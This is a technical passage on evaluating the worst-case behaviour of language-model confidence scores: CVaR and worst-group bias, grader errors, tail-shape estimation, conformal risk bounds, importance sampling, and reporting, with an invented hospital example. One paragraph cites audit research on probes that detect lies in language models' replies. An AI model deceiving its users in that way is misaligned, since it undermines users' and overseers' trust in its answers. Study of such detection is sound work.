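Estimates of CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, also tend to be too low on small samples. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a loss of 1 and the rest have no loss. The true CVaR over the worst 0.1% is 1. On a test set of 1,000 answers, the estimate is the largest loss, which is 0 in 37% of test sets and 1 in the rest, so the estimate averages 0.63.

### The lowest of many groups

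Suppose 20 groups all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.71, even though no group is worse than any other. The lowest would average about 0.74 with five groups and 0.67 with 100. Dividing the same data into more groups also makes each group smaller, which raises the standard error and lowers the expected minimum further.

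A minimum group size limits this problem, but the minimum should apply to right or wrong answers, whichever are fewer, rather than to the total. At an AUROC of 0.80, a group with at least 64 right and 64 wrong answers has a standard error of at most 0.05. In Jiang and colleagues' study of rare diseases, one model got only about 16 ultra-rare cases right, so the standard error of its AUROC of 0.571 could be as high as 0.12, however many cases it got wrong. Evaluators should list the groups that are too small to measure, because omitting them would make those groups look safe.

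Confidence intervals need to be wider when there are more groups. With 20 separate 95% intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one misses its true value. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by 20, which widens each interval from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors on either side. A lowest estimate of 0.71 then has an interval from 0.56 to 0.86, which includes 0.80.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all the groups. If the true AUROCs have variance τ² and each estimate has standard error σ, the adjusted figure for group *g* is

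$$\hat A_g=\bar A+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(A_g-\bar A)$$

An evaluator can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the observed figures. If the standard deviation of the 20 observed figures is 0.05, noise alone explains the differences and every adjusted figure is 0.80. If it is 0.07, the fraction in the formula is about one half, and an observed figure of 0.66 becomes 0.73.

Shrinkage is risky when the concern is one bad group among many good ones. If 19 groups have an observed AUROC of 0.80 and one has 0.50, the formula raises the bad group's estimate to about 0.66.

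The cleanest remedy, as with weak regions found by searching, is to measure the lowest group again on new answers. In the example with 20 equal groups, the second figure would average 0.80. Only the few lowest groups need new answers, so this takes fewer answers than repeating the whole evaluation. The second sample gives a fair estimate for the chosen group, but another group may still be the true worst.

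### Errors in the marking

More data doesn't correct a grader's mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 high-confidence answers, five of them wrong, and the grader marks 1% of correct answers as wrong. The grader adds about ten false errors to the five real ones, so the measured error rate is about 1.5% instead of 0.5%. A test set ten times as large would only narrow the interval around 1.5%.

Checking the 15 supposed errors by hand would remove the false ones, but it would miss confident errors that the grader marked as right. Such errors are likely if the grader is a language model with the same misconceptions as the model it grades, so evaluators should also check a random sample of the confident answers marked right.

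AUROC is less sensitive to random marking errors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a grader that reverses each mark with probability *p*:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=(1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC}+p$$

With *p* at 1%, an AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.941. But the formula is exact only when half of the answers are right. In rankings A and B, 90% of the answers are right, so the grader would mark about 108 answers wrong, including nine that are right, and AUROC would fall to about 0.91. In both cases, random grading errors move every scoring method's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so on average the order of the methods doesn't change.

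Systematic grading errors can change how confidence methods rank. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong, a confidence score that falls with length will look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared several ways of grading short answers, including language-model judges and word-overlap measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count word sequences shared with a reference answer. On two sets of reading questions, the judges and the word-overlap measures largely disagreed about which uncertainty methods were best.

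This makes it easy to favour a method by choosing how to mark the answers. When Ielanskyi and colleagues averaged over several judges, a simple score based on the least likely token in an answer was among the top three methods on 12.5% of the datasets. With the most favourable way of marking, that share rose to 50%. The share for answer length, used as an uncertainty score, rose from 31% to 56%.

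Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating AUROC separately with several judge models and prompts, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's average score reached 0.04, and four judges roughly halved it. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share, such as those caused by a wrong reference answer. They also recommend tasks that software can mark exactly, such as mathematics and programming.

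### Tail size and tail shape

CVaR measures the size of a tail. The shape of a tail is how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, describes shape with a tail index ξ. Among the losses beyond a high threshold, the share that exceed it by more than *y* is approximately

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

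where σ sets the scale. At ξ = 0 the tail falls exponentially, a positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that losses have an upper limit.

Two models can have the same CVaR but very different tail shapes. Suppose 5% of each model's answers exceed the same severity threshold, by 1 point on average, so their CVaR over the worst 5% is the same. If one model has an exponential tail, 0.0045% of its answers above the threshold exceed it by more than 10 points. If the other has a heavier tail, with ξ = 0.5, 0.83% do, about 180 times as many.

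Estimating ξ takes a lot of data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, proposes a protocol for anyone who claims that two models differ in tail shape as well as tail size. It has five requirements:

- The models have nearly the same mean severity. The whole 95% interval for the difference must lie within a tolerance set in advance, because a merely non-significant difference could result from too little data.
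- They have nearly the same CVaR over the worst 10%, by the same kind of test.
- Each model has at least 500 answers beyond the threshold.
- A goodness-of-fit test doesn't reject the formula for either model.
- The estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points in either direction.

If a pair meets all five, the claim still needs 95% intervals for ξ that don't overlap and a difference of more than 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, a standard test needs about 1,570 answers beyond the threshold from each model. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, that means about 31,400 answers per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many, about 125,600.

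Zhou tried the protocol on four open models, with one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from a standard toxicity test. Detoxify, a classifier, scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1. The protocol detected three kinds of false positive.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the tail-shape parameter ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The formula fitted well, but only 100 completions lay beyond the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

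The scale of the scores also made the tail look heavy when it wasn't. Very toxic completions have scores clustered just below the maximum of 1. When Zhou fitted the formula to these scores, ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2, which indicates a heavy tail, although a score with a maximum can't have one. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four models. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no maximum, ξ was between −0.18 and 0 at the 99th percentile. Squared error on a confidence score also has a maximum of 1, so it could produce the same false result.

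The last came from the choice of threshold. At the 97th percentile, one pair of models differed in ξ by 0.139 and met every condition except stability. This happened at none of the other four thresholds tested. The result did not count because one model's estimate changed too much at nearby thresholds.

Zhou then scored the same completions by how improbable their tokens were to a language model. This score has no maximum, but the formula still didn't fit any of the models, so the analysis stopped there. Zhou rejected the claim of a difference in tail shape for both scorers.

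The rejection is weaker than it sounds. With Detoxify, only one of the six pairs of models had similar enough means and tail sizes to compare. That pair's difference in ξ was 0.095, just below the minimum of 0.10. Even at the planned sample size, the protocol would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. Zhou also chose the 99th percentile for the final comparison after seeing the data. At that threshold, 30,000 prompts leave 300 completions in the tail, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.08. The two models could easily have different tail shapes. The study's stronger result is that the usual sample sizes are too small to show whether tail shapes differ, which is also a reason to distrust the earthquake-style slopes that Wang fitted to error severity.

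### Upper bounds on CVaR

Tail size is easier to measure, and an evaluator can put a guaranteed upper limit on it without assuming any shape for the tail. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, do this in four steps:

1. Sort the losses from a test set.
2. For each sorted loss, calculate a lower limit on the true share of cases with a loss no larger than that. Set the limits so that they all hold together with 95% probability. This doesn't require knowing how the losses are distributed, because the limits depend only on each loss's rank and the size of the test set.
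3. Construct the worst distribution of losses that these limits allow. Some share of cases will lie beyond the largest observed loss, and these get the maximum possible loss.
4. Calculate CVaR for that distribution. The true CVaR is no higher, with at least 95% probability.

The simplest version lowers every observed share by the same amount, which is 0.039 for 1,000 answers. Suppose ranking A has a confidence of 0.99 for its five top errors, 0.90 for its right answers and 0.10 for its other errors. Under squared error, its observed CVaR over the worst 10% is 0.06. The bound is 0.44 because it treats 3.9% of cases as having a loss of 1. Over the worst 1%, the bound is uninformative because it equals 1, the maximum possible loss.

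Snell and colleagues get tighter bounds by using limits closer to the observed shares in the tail. They also drop the limits for small losses, which don't affect CVaR. In a test of labelling objects in photographs, the simple version guaranteed a CVaR of at most 0.97 and theirs at most 0.42, when the actual values were 0.23 and 0.21. No method can remove the gap entirely. If 1,000 answers all have a loss of zero, the true CVaR over the worst 1% could still be 0.30.

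The same limits bound the mean, as well as VaR and CVaR at any level, so a user can change the measure after seeing the data. Comparing several scoring methods or thresholds takes more data, because the evaluator must divide the 5% chance of failure among them.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, go a step further and choose a threshold that keeps CVaR below a target. Their example is toxic text, where human ratings are reliable but expensive and machine scores are cheap but may be wrong:

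1. Generate several responses to each of many prompts, and collect a machine score and a human rating for every response.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the responses with machine scores below it. Record the worst human rating among them, or zero if none remain. This rating can only rise as the cut-off becomes more lenient.
3. Calculate CVaR over the prompts at each cut-off, and add a margin for sampling error.
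4. Start from the strictest cut-off and relax it for as long as CVaR plus the margin stays within the target.
5. In use, generate responses until one has a machine score below the chosen cut-off.

The guarantee holds even if the machine score is poor, but the system must then generate more responses before it finds one it can use. The main version of the method uses a normal approximation for the margin, so its guarantee is only approximate in finite samples. Two alternatives have exact guarantees, but they are more cautious and so require generating more responses. The experiments, on 10,000 prompts, used Detoxify in place of human raters and a deliberately biased copy of it as the machine score, so they don't test the method on real disagreement between people and software.

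The method would apply to confidence scores with little change. The cut-off would be a confidence threshold, and the loss would be the severity of the error if an accepted answer is wrong, and zero if the answer is right or withheld. Lowering the threshold never reduces any loss, which the method requires. The method would limit CVaR over all questions, including those the system declines, but not the error rate among accepted answers.

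### What exchangeability assumes

Conformal methods generally assume exchangeability, which means that the test questions and any future question are equally likely to appear in any order. Snell et al. and Chen et al. make the slightly stronger assumption that each case is drawn independently from the same source.

A test set can fail this condition in several ways. Users may start asking about new subjects, or attackers may choose questions because the model gets them wrong. Twenty rewordings of each of 50 questions give much less information than 1,000 independent questions, so a bound calculated as if they were independent will be too low.

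The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. CVaR can stay below its target overall while exceeding it among patients with ultra-rare diseases. An evaluator who wants a guarantee for each group needs to calculate a separate bound for each, as Snell and colleagues did for two groups of applicants to nursery schools. Each bound is then calculated from fewer cases.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

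When failures are very rare, most of the answers in a random sample provide almost no information about them. Importance sampling draws more cases from where failures are common, then gives each one a weight to correct for the extra sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful response to one particular query. They sample from an altered model that fails more often. If *p* is the probability of a response under the original model, *q* its probability under the altered model, and *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* samples is

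$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses and the altered model fails once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model produces about 50 failures. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures. Real weights vary between responses, and an estimate is unreliable if a few large weights dominate it.

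Using importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also estimated how often two models hallucinated in response to 20 leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage for the rarest failures. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can't correct a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about ten to one.

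These estimates describe repeated responses to a single query, while a user of a confidence score wants to know how often confident errors occur across different questions. The distinction matters because Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change a query's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Applying the method to confidence errors would require four changes:

- The sampling would have to favour risky questions instead of risky responses.
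- A failure would have to mean a wrong answer with confidence above a stated threshold.
- The answers and their confidence would have to come from the original model, since an altered one might be confident about different things.
- Every question would need a known chance of selection, and no question that could produce a confident error could have a chance of zero.

Suppose 5% of questions look risky and have a confident-error rate of 2%, while the rest have a rate of 0.01%. Drawing half of the sample from the risky questions then requires about a quarter as many answers as random sampling for the same precision. But each error on an ordinary question counts 19 times as much as one on a risky question, so a single ordinary error can change the estimate considerably.

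The saving can be much larger when a few inputs cause most failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million random queries. They tested three models on school mathematics problems whose numbers could be varied, and found that a small set of values caused most of the failures. In one problem, certain values accounted for about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors. By sampling those values more often, they needed up to 156 times fewer queries. That figure is a best case, because they counted every wrong answer as a failure, whatever the model's confidence, and because ordinary questions rarely come from a template with known probabilities and exact solutions.

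### Redrawn data and new training runs

If a confidence score comes from a trained probe, the result also depends on random choices made in training. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, separate this effect from variation in the data. They trained probes for three audit tasks, including detecting lies in language models' replies. For each setting they ran 64 experiments, combining eight random seeds for the data with eight for the training. In the lie-detection task, the data seed determined which statements and replies the probe learned from and which statements it was tested on, while the training seed determined the probe's starting weights and other random steps in training.

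They report variation from the data and from training separately. For the data, they average the eight training runs within each data seed and calculate a 95% interval from the eight means. For training, they give the standard deviation across training seeds. A standard deviation and an interval for a mean measure different things, so readers can't directly compare the widths of the two bands.

Treating the 64 runs as independent would make the result look too precise. Suppose redrawing the data changes AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.03, and retraining changes it with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error of the overall mean is then 0.011, but a calculation that ignores the grouping gives 0.004. Repeating only the training understates the uncertainty even more, because the data stay the same. For example, the narrow range of AUROCs across Alves and Vermeersch's 100 refits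 doesn't include the uncertainty from using a single test set.

The variation attributed to the data depends on what the researchers redraw. In the study's fairness task, every data seed used the same pool of audit queries, so the data interval leaves out the effect of drawing different queries. The true values the probe had to predict came from samples that changed with the training seed, so some sampling noise appears in the training band instead.

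Goyal and colleagues also draw contour plots from the best of the 64 test results in each setting. This overstates typical performance, the opposite of the bias from reporting the lowest group. If 64 independent runs have the same true AUROC and their measured values have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will be about 0.05 too high on average. The paper's line plots show the mean, which is a better estimate of how a single trained probe will perform.

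Neither band covers a change in the kind of question. With the most data and full access to the models' internals, the lie-detection probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other types.

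## How to report worst-case behaviour

Rankings A and B have the same AUROC, but someone who reviews the 100 least confident answers will find 95 of the 100 errors in A and only 55 in B. Someone who acts on the ten most confident answers should choose B, because A has five errors among those ten. The choice of metrics therefore depends on how people will use the confidence score.

### Matching metrics to the decision

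| Use of the score | Main figure | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding doubtful answers | Error rate among accepted answers | Coverage, overall and by group |
| Passing doubtful cases to a person | Accepted errors per 1,000 cases | Number of cases passed on, and the person's own error rate |
| Ranking cases for review | Share of errors found within the review budget | Severity of the errors missed |
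| Comparing scoring methods in research | AUROC with an interval | Risk-coverage curve, and the lowest result on any dataset |

Seifi and colleagues follow this principle by evaluating ranking with AUROC and the withholding of answers with coverage at a fixed risk. To test how a score would work in deployment, they choose one threshold for each model and method, using at most 60 examples from each benchmark, and apply it unchanged to every benchmark.

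AUROC alone is enough when a researcher is screening several scores for the same answers, the errors are about equally serious, and nobody will act on the scores yet. It is no longer enough once someone chooses a threshold or needs to protect a particular group.

The scores being compared must also belong to the same answers. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECUASn* that comparing AUROC between two systems that gave different answers is like comparing it between two different datasets. One system may have the higher AUROC only because its errors are easier to recognise. This limits the usual argument that AUROC allows comparisons between models of different accuracy.

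### A report for an invented system

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer nurses' questions about medicines. Answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 go straight to the nurse, and a pharmacist handles the rest. The hospital tests the system on 5,000 questions, and the model gives only four levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,190 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1,786 | 14 |
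| 0.80 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 524 | 376 |

Before the test, the hospital divided the questions into four types.

| Type of question | Answers | Accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doses | 2,000 | 1,300 | 6 (0.5%) |
| Interactions between drugs | 1,400 | 800 | 5 (0.6%) |
| Storage and supply | 1,200 | 780 | 3 (0.4%) |
| Children's doses | 400 | 120 | 10 (8.3%) |

A compact report could then have eight rows. The intervals are at 95%, and the worst group's interval is wider to account for selecting that group from four.

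| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Data and averaging | 5,000 questions from one hospital, pooled; one model, one run |
| AUROC | 0.878 (0.864 to 0.892) |
| Error rate at the intended coverage of 60% | 24 of 3,000 accepted answers, or 0.8% (0.5% to 1.2%) |
| High-confidence errors, at 0.99 | 10 of 1,200 answers; 2% of all errors |
| Tail measure | CVaR of 2.8 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, over the worst 0.2% of questions (10 questions) |
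| Worst group | Children's doses: 10 of 120 accepted answers wrong, or 8.3% (3.9% to 16.9%); coverage 30% |
| Stability: error rate among accepted answers with 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 words of patient notes before the question | 0.8%, 0.9%, 0.9%, 1.1%, 3.1% (worst point: 90 of 2,900) |
| Cases read by a pharmacist | All 24 accepted errors, and 200 random accepted answers marked right |

Nothing in the first four rows is alarming. A calibrated score would produce about 12 errors among 1,200 answers at 0.99, and this one produces 10. But 7 of those errors are among the 40 answers about children's doses. The pharmacist who read those 7 answers found that the model had given the adult dose each time.

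For the tail measure, the loss is the severity of an accepted error, or zero if the answer is right or goes to a pharmacist. Of the 24 accepted errors, 4 have a severity of 4, 6 have a severity of 2 and 14 have a severity of 0.5, so the worst ten average 2.8. This average is an estimate from ten questions, and the simplest guaranteed upper bound is 4, the maximum, so the hospital can't rule out a much worse tail.

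Staff know in advance when a question concerns a child, so the hospital can send all of those questions to a pharmacist. That adds 120 questions to the pharmacists' workload and cuts the accepted errors from 24 to 14, or 0.5% of 2,880 answers. If the ten errors removed are the four most severe, three of severity 2 and three of severity 0.5, the CVaR falls from 2.8 to 0.95. The hospital should confirm these gains on new questions, because it chose the rule after seeing the results. Based on the stability row, the hospital could also limit patient notes to 2,000 words.

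The last row contains the largest uncertainty. The pharmacist found no missed errors among the 200 answers marked right, but the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, the 2,976 answers marked right would contain about 44 missed errors, which would raise the error rate from 0.8% to 2.3%, well outside the interval in the third row.

The comparison should also include the pharmacists' mistakes. If they make mistakes on 1% of the 2,000 questions passed to them, the whole service makes 44 errors in 5,000 questions, 20 of them by the pharmacists.

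### What researchers report now

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AUROC and the risk-coverage curve as the common ways to judge whether uncertainty scores help with decisions. Liang and colleagues list the share of wrong answers above a fixed confidence threshold, such as 80%, among the less-used metrics.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors, which score how likely an answer is to be false or unsupported, on 17 datasets. It ranks the detectors mainly by AUROC, averaged within each type of task. For each model, every detector scores the same responses, so the comparisons are fair. The paper also reports results for each dataset, which vary widely. For Qwen3-14B, a probe that predicts semantic entropy has a mean AUROC of 0.729 over eight question-answering datasets, but its AUROC on individual datasets ranges from 0.547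 to 0.863.

Li, Fang and colleagues' benchmark uses the full test set to decide whether a high score means a right or a wrong answer, a weakness that matters more for worst cases. No AUROC in their main table is below 0.50, which suggests that they reverse any score that does worse than chance. In Jiang and colleagues' study of rare diseases, one confidence score had an AUROC of 0.36 on the rarest diseases. Reversing it would make a dangerous result look respectable, at 0.64, but a clinician has no test labels to show that the score needs reversing.

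The same rule makes useless detectors look better on small datasets. Li, Fang and colleagues evaluate one model on only 33 answers from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. If 10 of those were of one kind and 23 of the other, a random score would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 if we always chose the more favourable direction. They give intervals for some results, including one on HumanEval that runs from 0.30 to 0.77.

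*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports seven metrics side by side for 21 uncertainty methods. Three measure ranking, three measure calibration, and one, AURC, is meant to represent coverage. The paper then averages each method's rank over all seven metrics.

The average rank counts one property twice because it includes both AURC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is 1 minus AURC. For one score on trivia questions, the two figures are 22.51% and 77.48%. Averaging ranks can also hide a failure, since a method that came first on six metrics and last of 16 on the seventh would have an average rank of 3.1.

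Maximum calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin, is the only worst-case figure among the seven. A report should also give the number of answers in that bin, because a single answer can determine the result.

Reporting several metrics lets readers check them against each other. For one agreement-based score on school mathematics problems, Ou and colleagues report a mean squared error of 2.85% and an ECE of 42.64%. ECE can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error, which is 16.9% here, so the two figures can't both be right for the same confidence values. A reader who saw only the squared error would have thought the score was excellent.

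### One cost for the answer and its confidence

Estienne and colleagues object to separate metrics for answers and confidence because users experience the two together. They propose a family of costs, ECUAS, that averages over the possible costs of rejecting an answer. A parameter *n* sets the weights, and a smaller *n* penalises confident errors more heavily. For open-ended questions, an answer with confidence *s* has these costs:

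| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| *n* = 0 | 1 − *s* | 1 − *s* − ln(1 − *s*) |
| *n* = 1 | (1 − *s*)² | 1 + *s*² |

With *n* = 0, the average cost is 1 minus the equal-weight version of the Behavioral Alignment Score. With *n* = 1, it is the error rate plus the mean squared error of the confidence. As *n* grows, the average cost approaches the error rate.

Estienne and colleagues recommend *n* = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 455 trivia questions, which they marked by hand, show how much the choice of *n* matters.

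| Metric (lower is better) | Probability of the answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.119 | 0.108 |
| AURC | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| ECUAS, *n* = 0 | 0.272 | 0.462 |
| ECUAS, *n* = 1 | 0.182 | 0.188 |
| ECUAS, *n* = 128 | 0.120 | 0.109 |

AURC barely separates the two methods because it does not depend on the numerical scale of the scores. Stated confidence is much worse at *n* = 0, because its confident errors are heavily penalised, but slightly better at *n* = 128, because its answers are more accurate.

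The family assumes that users take the stated probabilities at face value. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit someone who will find a threshold by experiment and doesn't need interpretable probabilities.

ECUAS, like the Behavioral Alignment Score, is an average, so a few confident errors barely change it. A team that adopts it would still need to report the number of those errors and the result for the worst group.

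The same study reports an error rate of 0.231 and an AURC of 0.673 for a Ministral model's stated confidence. That AURC is impossibly high, because at that error rate it could reach only 0.57 even if the model were more confident in every error than in every right answer. The likely cause is how the software treated tied confidences, so a report that includes AURC should state how it handles ties.

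### Checks on a high AUROC

A very high AUROC may come from a flaw in the test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods of detecting hallucinations on six datasets. In four of them, the prompt contained both the correct answer and a false one. On one of these four, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording had an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. The paper's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

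They describe three checks for every AUROC above 0.85:

- Resample the test answers 1,000 times. The lower end of the 95% interval must be above 0.80.
- Shuffle the right and wrong labels 30 times. The mean AUROC should be close to 0.50.
- Compare the method with the wording baseline. Its AUROC must be more than 0.05 higher.

The final verdict depends on the first and third checks. Of the eight results in the verification table, three passed, all on the HaluBench dataset. But the main results table has 16 values above 0.85, and 11 of them don't appear in the verification table. Some values also conflict between the two tables. For example, DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, a set of medical questions, is 0.890 in one and 0.55 in the other.

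The second check, shuffling the labels, can only reveal a fault in the calculation, because it gives an average AUROC of 0.50 for any set of scores. The third check works only if the baseline uses the same shortcut as the method. On MedHallu, one method had an AUROC of 1.00 and the wording baseline had 0.71 in the main table. That gap would pass the check, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the perfect score to the way the dataset was built. Evaluators should therefore try several simple baselines, such as the length of the answer or a predictor that reads only the question.

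None of these checks would reveal ranking A's five confident errors. Its AUROC of 0.95 has an interval from about 0.91 to 0.99, and the errors could occur without a shortcut in the data. Finding them requires counting the errors at the top of the ranking and having someone read them.

### Fixing groups, levels and thresholds in advance

Reporting more metrics gives authors more chances to emphasise a flattering number. It also makes it more likely that one metric will show a difference by chance, as happens when a report compares many groups.

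The remedy is to write down the groups, tail levels and thresholds before looking at the test results. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for an image classifier, specifying 315 rules that combined five confidence scores, up to 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes. It used separate images to train the classifier, fit the scores, choose the thresholds and run the final test, and widened every error bound to account for all 315 rules.

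This protection requires more data. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a single rule needs 59 accepted answers with no errors. With 315 rules, each needs 171. When Gogulapati had only 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had no threshold that could meet the 5% target.

Gogulapati also reports the target, the guaranteed bound and the observed error rate separately. With 1,000 calibration images, the rule chosen for one score had a bound within the 5% target, and 2.05% of the test answers it accepted were wrong. When no threshold met the target, he recorded the result as "not certified" and the error rate as undefined. Recording the error rate as zero would have made a system that accepts nothing look perfect. The experiment covers one classifier trained once on one dataset, so it is better evidence for the procedure than for the ranking of the scores.

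A developer who chooses the groups in advance can still choose easy ones. If the hospital had combined children's and adult doses in one group, the worst group's error rate would have fallen from 8.3% to 1.1% with no change to the system. Requiring at least 150 accepted answers per group would have removed children's doses from the comparison.

It helps if the people who bear the risk, here the pharmacists and the children's ward, choose the groups. A developer should also publish the confidence, mark and question type for each answer, so that others can regroup the results. Someone who later finds a weak group that wasn't on the list should still report it, but label it as an unplanned finding.

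### Ranking systems by a single number

Someone who has to buy one system, or rank twenty, has to decide how to combine the eight rows. But a single number always reflects some user's priorities. A general benchmark could publish one ranking for high coverage and another for the most confident answers, since its users make different decisions.

A buyer with a specific use can first set limits on the worst cases, then rank the systems that meet them by one figure. The hospital might require an error rate of at most 2% in every group, then choose the qualifying system with the highest coverage. The medicine system fails because its error rate on children's doses is 8.3%. If pharmacists handle all of those questions, the worst remaining group is drug interactions, with an error rate of 0.6%. The upper end of its interval, adjusted for three groups, is 1.7%, so the system qualifies, but its coverage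 falls from 60% to 57.6%.
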